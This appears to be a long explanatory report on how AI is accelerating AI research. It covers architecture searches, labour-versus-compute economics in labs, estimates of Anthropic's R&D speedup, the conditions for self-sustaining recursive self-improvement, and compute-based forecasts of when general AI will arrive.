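After 80 rounds at 150 million parameters, the team scaled its best design up to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, the design beat its baseline in every category, including predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from long passages. The comparison was fairly strict because each design got the same total FLOP, so one that needed more computation per token trained on less text.

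The searches described so far split their budgets between N and c very differently. The computing times below come from different hardware, and the last one assumes an H100 running at 25% of its peak.

| Search | Designs or versions tested | Computing time per test |
|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | around 10 trillion | less than a millisecond on one processor core |
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | up to 21 GPU-hours |
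| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | about 10,000 | 1.4 GPU-hours |
| Xu and colleagues, exploration | 1,773 | 5.6 GPU-hours |
| Liu and colleagues | at most 80 | about 15 GPU-hours |

Both teams' final models are still tiny. Liu and colleagues' model took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Either model could lose its lead at larger sizes, as the Evolved Transformer did.

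### When brute force works

A computer can search through many designs only if scoring each one takes little computing time. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a simple case, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the error falls. That allows nearly 300 tests a day on one GPU, compared with 12 a year if each test took a month.

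The score used to compare designs also has to reflect how capable they are. A language model that could see the next token, for example, would predict it perfectly but be useless. Xu and colleagues therefore checked that changing later tokens never affected how a network processed earlier ones, and stopped any run whose loss was suspiciously low. Liu and colleagues combined three measures because, when they scored designs only on text prediction, the improvements carried over less reliably to other tasks.

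Good designs have to be common enough in the search space to find. If one design in 100 is good and each test takes 15 H100-hours, or about $40, a random search costs about $4,000 on average to find one good design. If only one in ten million is good, as when AutoML-Zero fitted linear formulas, the search costs about $400 million at the same price per test. Expert-made search spaces and language models both avoid that cost by drawing on what people have already worked out.

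Finally, how much a result is worth depends on whether it transfers to full size. The agents that spent $38,000 to save 2% of the steps in the speedrun gained almost nothing if the trick works only on a 124-million-parameter model. If it also saved 2% of the cost of a $310 million training run, it would be worth about $6 million.

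## How researchers and computation combine in AI laboratories

An AI laboratory needs researchers to design tests of whether an improvement to a small model also works at full size, and chips to run those tests. It has to decide how much to spend on each.

### Where the money goes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models. The company filings that Denain and Wu studied allow a fuller breakdown for two Chinese firms in 2025. The table combines the spending figures from the first section with Denain and Wu's estimates for final training runs, assuming both cover the same months. It leaves out the cost of serving customers.

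| Company | Staff | Final training runs | Experiments and other research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 25% | 17% | 58% |
| Z.ai | 28% | 9% | 63% |

Experiments were the largest item at both firms in these figures. The figures don't show that the share spent on staff has fallen since Cottier's estimate, because he looked at the cost of particular models and the filings cover whole companies.

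Excluding final training runs, staff account for about 30% of research spending at each company. Under certain conditions, an input's share of spending also measures how productive it is, because a firm would shift money between pay and chips until an extra dollar brought the same return from either. At that point, 1% more staff would raise research effort by about 0.3%, and 1% more compute would raise it by about 0.7%.

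Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though those totals include the cost of serving customers.

### The constant-elasticity formula

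A budget share tells a laboratory what a small change would do. If AI multiplied its research labour by ten, it would need a formula that covers large changes too. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use the standard one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Economists call the formula a constant-elasticity formula because σ stays the same whatever mix of inputs the laboratory uses. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). Doubling both inputs always doubles F.

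Suppose compute stays constant and the two inputs have equal weights. This is how much research effort grows:

| Increase in research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 100 times | 35 times | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 32 times | 1.6 times |

In the last column r is −1.5, so ten times the labour enters the formula as 10^(−1.5), or about 0.03. The average of 1 and that number is about 0.516, and raising it to the power −2/3 gives about 1.55. Even an infinite number of researchers would raise the total only to 1.59, because they would have more ideas than the chips could test.

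### What four laboratories' records show

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. When computation gets cheaper relative to pay, a laboratory that can easily swap one for the other buys much more computation per employee. σ is the slope when the logarithm of computation per employee is plotted against the logarithm of the price ratio. They collected 27 observations, each covering one laboratory for one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

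The slope gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of FLOP. They reasoned that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, so an experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

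The same spending records can suggest that researchers and compute are substitutes or that they are complements, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold relative to pay, while the compute needed to train a frontier model grows a hundredfold. An experiment the size of a frontier model then costs ten times as much relative to pay. Suppose also that the laboratory shifts more of its budget from staff to compute over the same years. Researchers and compute look like substitutes if compute is measured in FLOP, because its share of the budget rose as its price fell, but they look like complements if it is measured in frontier-size experiments, because the price of those rose.

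The data can't show which count is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so the rest was about nine times as large. The two sources may define training differently. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong value would not affect the first estimate.

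It weakens the second version more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is the most important quantity in this version, is constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the elasticity of −0.10 means only that staff numbers hardly varied with the price ratio after accounting for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

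The first estimate is also less secure than it looks:

| Data or method | Elasticity, counting FLOP | Elasticity, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated another way | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar. But with different compute prices, the elasticity of substitution is 0.89, which is below 1 and makes the inputs mild complements even when compute is measured in FLOP.

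The first version is also doubtful on theoretical grounds. If counting FLOP were right, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but it did, drastically. How far the second version holds depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. If a result at a thousandth of full size always held at full size, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments. That alone wouldn't change σ, but a steady improvement in extrapolating from small runs would reduce the need for large ones. The Evolved Transformer, which won at small sizes but lost at large ones, shows why laboratories still run large tests.

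### Turning compute into research labour

So far, labour has meant people. Once an AI can do a researcher's job, a laboratory can also get labour by running copies of it:

L = H + AK_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, and K_inf is the compute available for running the AI. c is the compute one copy needed when the AI first appeared, and A is how much more efficient the algorithms have become since. The national median salary of $140,000 would pay to run nearly six H100s all year, so an AI researcher that needs fewer chips costs less than a person on that salary.

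Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and uses 6,000 H100s to run AI researchers, each of which needs six chips and does the work of one person. The laboratory then has the labour of 2,000 people. If the AIs find a way to run on three chips each, it has the labour of 3,000 without hiring anyone or buying hardware. The larger workforce may then find the next improvement sooner.

Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop would make progress explosive while the amount of hardware stays the same. They assume that

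dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

where θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. If φ is above 1, proportional improvements get easier to find, and if it is below 1, they get harder. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for the waste when many researchers work side by side. Explosive growth requires:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
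| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

For example, if φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the third condition holds (0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1) and the others fail. The first condition is very hard to meet, because if φ were above 1, a human team of constant size could already produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Whether AI researchers could set off such an explosion on existing chips therefore depends heavily on σ, whose value their data did not settle.

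Laboratories have started moving chips from experiments to AI labour. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, which can't have been above 1%.

### How much more research gets done

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

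Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when AI lets them write eight times as much code. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half.

The increase in total output hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move time away from coding once it became fast. AI would then have to make them 23 times as fast at coding for them to produce eight times the code, and their total output would rise by a factor of 2.75. If the two are close substitutes, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, so a speedup of 4.2 times would be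 enough, and total output would rise by a factor of 3.1.

The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, programmers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable work. Adjusting for the extra lines, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to about twofold. He considers 2.5 a reasonable central figure for coding agents alone, but notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

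Research also needs experiments, so the pace of progress rises by less than researchers' output. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher quoted earlier on data filtering, suggests that

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 1 and γ at 0.45. With compute unchanged, making researchers 2.8 times as productive multiplies the pace of progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive.

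METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI had changed their work, and the median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times the value and 3 times the speed. On one version of the question, they estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The upward trend is more believable than the levels. Open-source programmers in the earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

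Anthropic staff reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026, around the time they were using Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April. Greenblatt examined that number in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, it means that AI tools are as useful to Anthropic as making every technical employee four times faster at all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, which he considers very unlikely. Anthropic's technical report on the model said that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, and that it helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement.

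AI's judgement is improving too. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Models can also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

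Anthropic proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they split compute among uses. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027.

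### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a laboratory so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

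METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, which may mean that the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were and so exaggerated the acceleration.

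METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had influenced the speedup in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's rough calculation from lines of code gave about the same number, but both estimates are so imprecise that the agreement could be a coincidence.

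Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether researchers and compute are substitutes. METR could still publish its conclusion that it saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

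Some informed observers had expected a much smaller effect. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Including models that Anthropic hadn't released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research by July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

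The benchmarks also favour the work AI does best. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that many of the tasks have clear answers, so it is uncertain whether models are improving twice as fast at messier work.

### Credit for the extra experiments

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute does explain much of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI.

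Tadepalli starts from Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive. They have twice as many ideas worth testing, so each extra chip contributes more progress than before. A laboratory that can buy chips at a constant price should keep adding them until the return on one more chip falls back to its old level, which happens when experiment compute has also doubled. The pace of progress then rises by

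2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute, with the remaining 20% unexplained.

Some of what the staff told METR fits this account. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and others described trying many more ideas at once. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, so the split depends on the assumptions behind that inference. The last row follows directly from the formula.

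| Assumption | AI's share of the credit it splits with compute |
|---|---|
| Chips at a constant price and full adjustment | 55% |
| Marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling | 80% |
| Anthropic has made less than a third of the ideal increase | 80% or more |
| Exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute | 90% |

Tadepalli accepts that the first assumption is probably false. A laboratory has to buy extra chips in a tight market or divert them from training and customers, so the cost rises as it uses more. But the cost would have to rise very steeply to restore METR's figure. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling of the chips used.

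He also doubts that Anthropic would have been so slow to adjust, since compute allocation is among the decisions laboratories watch most closely. Laboratory budgets are evidence against a labour exponent of 0.9. If MiniMax and Z.ai spend their money well, the exponent is nearer 0.3, which would give AI even less credit than Tadepalli does. By 2026, though, some research compute was used to run AI researchers, and that share should be counted as labour.

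Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In the example above, taking the AI away but keeping the extra chips would leave progress 1.37 times as fast as before. But the laboratory added those chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, so without AI, progress would not have sped up. METR's larger share is reasonable for explaining what caused the acceleration. Tadepalli's split is more useful for deciding how to slow it, because it implies that limiting experiment compute would have a large effect even if AI kept getting better at research. Figures for how Anthropic's experiment compute changed over the past two years would replace most of his assumptions.

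### When acceleration would sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a single step up, or the start of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues tried to find the dividing line in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in hardware or human staff. The calculation has three steps:

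1. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew about threefold a year. Improvements get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency needed a doubling of effort to keep up the pace.
2. Doubling a model's efficiency is worth as much as doubling its training compute, which adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort. That takes an increase of about 15% per point.

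Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Acceleration would sustain itself only if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave no benefit at the start and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

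Even an average of 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported and covers people's work rather than the whole research process. Under Greenblatt's formula with compute unchanged, a fourfold gain in people's work would make research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% faster per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase in the effect per point. If the whole 2.1-fold gain had come from the last five points, each would have added about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

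The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Putting other published estimates into the same calculation gives:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis of the estimate | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues used | 15% |
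| 6-fold | Finished models, from Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9% |
| 10-fold | The whole training process, from Epoch AI | 7% |

With the faster estimates, 9% per point would be about enough. But if research effort is now growing fivefold a year because laboratories run so many coding agents, and efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to 23%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives only weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

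Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost one unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain, and improving it further can never raise the gain above 2-fold. The part AI improves can also be small, as with AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine, which saved 1% of Gemini's training time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea is cheap, as with code that makes chips run faster, and less where it is expensive, as with new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up briefly, until the expensive part limits it.

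Limited hardware could also stop the process. The calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as more training compute. But most of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appeared only in large training runs. If AI researchers mainly find methods like that, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will end up with methods that its models are too small to benefit from.

### An experiment to measure the elasticity

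Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree too widely for further argument to settle the matter. In the most direct test, a laboratory would give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, in which prices, staff numbers and model sizes all changed together.

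Such an experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper versions. In one, AI agents take the place of the additional researchers. In the other, managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers might not be precise enough. With equal weights in the constant-elasticity formula, these are the results that different elasticities imply:

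| Change to a team's resources | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.5 times the effort | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Ten times the labour | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| A tenth of the compute | 46% of the effort | 32% | 16% |

Nobody can reliably distinguish a gain of 1.5 times from one of 1.3 by asking managers to imagine it. Experiments that changed labour or compute tenfold would separate the possibilities far better. AI agents make it practical to increase labour that much, and cutting some teams' compute to a tenth would free chips for other work during the experiment.

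The laboratory would also have to vary the size of the model the teams try to improve. If teams working on a model ten times larger need ten times the compute to make the same progress, Whitfill and Wu were right to count frontier experiments. If they can do just as well with the same small runs, FLOP are the better measure. Each team's method would need a final test at full size, which is the expensive part.

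## Forecasting what a route to general AI would need

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster who knew the precise elasticity of substitution between labour and computation would still have to estimate how much of each AGI will take. Those amounts depend on how developers build it. They could write the knowledge in by hand, as Cyc's staff tried to, or keep scaling up networks that learn from data. They could also discover how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way, simulate evolution until something intelligent appeared, or scan a particular brain and copy it in software, which is called brain emulation.

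| Route | Main input | Main unknown | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded knowledge | Expert labour | How much there is to write down | 2,000 person-years for Cyc, which fell short |
| Scaled learning | Training compute and data | How much compute is enough | Around 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020, give or take many factors of ten |
| Brain-inspired learning | A scientific discovery | How the brain learns | Possibly under $10 million of training compute, once somebody makes the discovery |
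| Simulated evolution | Compute | How lucky evolution was | About 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Brain emulation | Brain scans and compute | How much detail the copy needs | More than 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run |

We can't use these estimates to rank the routes, because each leaves out something different. Ten million dollars might pay for training a brain-inspired program, but nobody can estimate the cost of the discovery that has to come first.

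### Moravec's comparison with the brain

The simplest forecasts estimate how fast the brain calculates and predict human-level AI when computers reach that speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such a forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) recounts, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second and expected both a supercomputer of that speed and human-level AI by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but AI had not reached human level by then.

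In a later essay for the online magazine Edge, Moravec gave a higher figure, 10¹⁴ calculations a second. He started with the retina, whose calculations are the best understood in the nervous system. Dozens of neurons at each of its million effective pixels check for a visible edge about ten times a second. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 calculations for each check, so it can match the retina with about a billion calculations a second. Moravec's total implies that the whole brain does 100,000 times as much.

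An H100 peaks at ten times that speed and rents for less than $3 an hour, so if speed were all that mattered, human-level thinking would already cost less than the minimum wage.

Moravec's figure assumes that programmers find an efficient replacement for each small group of neurons. Copying every neuron separately would take more computation, perhaps much more. But Moravec points out that it would also save work, because programmers with a wiring diagram and good models of neurons wouldn't have to find those replacements. Brain emulation would therefore use more computation but wouldn't require understanding how the brain thinks.

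### The cost of repeating evolution

Simulated evolution would take even less understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence blindly, so a large enough simulation might do it again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined the strength of this argument in *How hard is artificial intelligence?* According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, they estimated that matching the computation behind the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law.

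*Superintelligence reading group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's later book, describes a hypothetical project that can afford 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. Together they would do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would still fall short by a factor of between 10¹⁰ and 10²⁰. At the pace of hardware progress when the guide came out, another 35 years would shrink the shortfall by a factor of only 10⁵.

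Even these figures may be too low, because people can only observe a history in which intelligence evolved. If it evolved on just one Earth-like planet in a million, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded on their own. A project repeating the process would then need a million attempts on average, which would raise 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Shulman and Bostrom examined the timing of evolutionary events and abilities that evolved more than once in separate lineages. They concluded that this evidence could answer the objection wholly or partly, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

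### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined several such comparisons into one forecast. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford that much. The table gives approximate figures for her anchors. The figures for brain-sized networks come from a simplified version of her calculation, which uses the formula C ≈ 6ND with the 300 trillion parameters and 10 trillion examples that Yudkowsky quotes.

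| Anchor | Reasoning | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years, times 1,000 because computers may learn less efficiently | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-second tasks | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, trained on very long tasks | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, week-long tasks | 600,000 times the figure for one second | 10³⁴ |
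| Brain-sized network, year-long tasks | 32 million times the figure for one second | 6 × 10³⁵ |
| Evolution | All the calculation in the brains of our ancestors and other animals | 10⁴¹ |

Task length matters because a model may have to work through a whole task before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% because companies could already have afforded a run of roughly that size, and nobody had produced transformative AI. Overall, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

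A simple formula shows what drives a forecast like this:

years to wait = log(R / C₀) / log g

R is the compute required with today's methods, C₀ is the compute used in today's largest training run, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If R is 10³⁵ FLOP, effective compute still had to grow by a factor of 10¹² at that point.

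Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra expected g to be about 3.6. John Crox checked the forecast against data for 2020 to 2025 and found that g was 10.7. The wait is 22 years at 3.6, until 2042, and under 12 years at 10.7, until about 2032. The median forecast from a fuller model that Tom Davidson published in 2023 also moved earlier, from 2043 to 2030, when Crox put in the measured growth rates.

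Cotra's forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from underestimating better methods. She expected them to reduce the compute needed for training by about 30% a year, but they made training three times as efficient each year. Her main evidence was image recognition, where the compute needed to match a famous network from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. But by 2019 matching the 2012 network was easy, and progress on harder tasks has been faster. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

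The anchors themselves mattered less. With g at 10.7, a thousandfold error in R moves the date by only three years.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, thinks no comparison with the brain can supply R. He argues in his essay that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third.

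He compares the anchors to a forecast based on electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. They use computation differently too, so he sees no reason for the totals to match. He also expects developers to find an approach missing from Cotra's model, rather than a faster version of the one it included.

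Yudkowsky tested her assumptions against the past. If better methods halve the compute needed only every two or three years, a design from before the transformer should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. He found that hard to believe, and later research supports him. Even the lowest published estimates of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an earlier design, are above threefold.

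The usual reply is that the anchors give an upper bound on when AGI will arrive. Cotra's report argues that once somebody can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will plausibly have built it, either that way or more cheaply. A new architecture would then make AGI arrive earlier than forecast, and uncertainty about which architecture will succeed wouldn't matter much to the bound. But Cotra didn't treat her dates as a firm upper limit, because other problems, such as a shortage of suitable data, could cause delays.

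The reply works only if brute force can succeed at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it could, because he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. That now looks wrong, although today's models also rely on reinforcement learning and other additions. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach has yet replaced deep learning, and progress has stayed measurable in effective compute. Developers know how fast effective compute is growing, but they still don't know Yudkowsky's third quantity, which is how much of it AGI needs.

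### Whether a brain-like algorithm would need less

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety and brain-like AI, argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the right algorithm could make R very small. He assumes that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm quite unlike deep learning, that people could understand this algorithm, and that nobody has worked it out yet. He says he doesn't fully believe these assumptions.

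If so, the lifetime anchor applies, and Cotra was wrong to multiply it by 1,000. She did this partly because artificial networks need far more data than a person does, but a program using the brain's algorithm should learn from about as much data as a brain. Without the multiplier, training takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $3 million on H100s rented at $2.74 an hour and running at a quarter of their peak speed. Byrnes puts the chance that training would cost under $10 million at more than one in four.

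He thinks the true figure could be even lower, because 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is an estimate for simulating neurons, which a programmer wouldn't have to do. For example, some circuits of neurons produce a steady rhythm. Simulating one might require tracking 30 neurons and all their connections, while a program could get the same rhythm from one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to copy its behaviour perfectly struggled to run the copy at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had a clock speed a thousand times higher. Rougher copies that played the games well enough had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

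In the same essay, Byrnes estimates what a finished AGI would need to run. The brain sends between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals through its synapses each second, and he allows one FLOP for each. He also thinks the brain's learned knowledge takes up at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with a top graphics card from 2023 will be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 3,000 times the upper end of his range.

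Byrnes's estimates exclude the research needed to find the algorithm. Once it is found, he expects developers to spend perhaps three to six years building software, chips and expertise around it. Human insight is the scarce input on this route, and more chips help only if they speed up the search for ideas.

The opposing view is that there is no special algorithm to find. On this view, any flexible network with a good learning method gains ability roughly in line with the computation it spends on learning, and the human brain is a larger primate brain that trains for longer. One version of this argument ranks brains and artificial networks on a single scale, with a honey bee at 10¹⁷ operations, a raven at 2 × 10²², GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and a person at 10²⁵. The order looks sensible, but it does so only if one judges GPT-3 to be cleverer than a raven.

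Experiments give this view partial support. Convolutional networks matched vision transformers when Smith and colleagues gave them similar compute, and xLSTM performed about as well as ordinary transformers. The old LSTM did worse, at least in Gundlach and colleagues' small tests. Calling the LSTM inflexible would reconcile this result with the theory, but that would be an after-the-fact explanation. A strict version of the theory also can't explain why better methods have been tripling the efficiency of training each year. And developers have trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, yet AI companies still need human researchers, so either the estimate for the brain is too low or the way a system learns also matters.

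### If compute stops growing so fast

The growth rate of 10.7 is the product of a 3.6-fold yearly increase in compute and a threefold yearly gain from better methods. Multiplying them is misleading if the second depends on the first. Gundlach and colleagues found that many methods help only in large training runs, and Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of such methods rather than from inventing new ones.

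Suppose half of the yearly gain from better methods, on a logarithmic scale, comes from using them in bigger runs. If compute stopped growing, methods would improve 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold. A tenfold increase in effective compute, which now takes one year, would then take more than four. A forecaster who assumed that methods would keep improving threefold a year would expect it to take about two.

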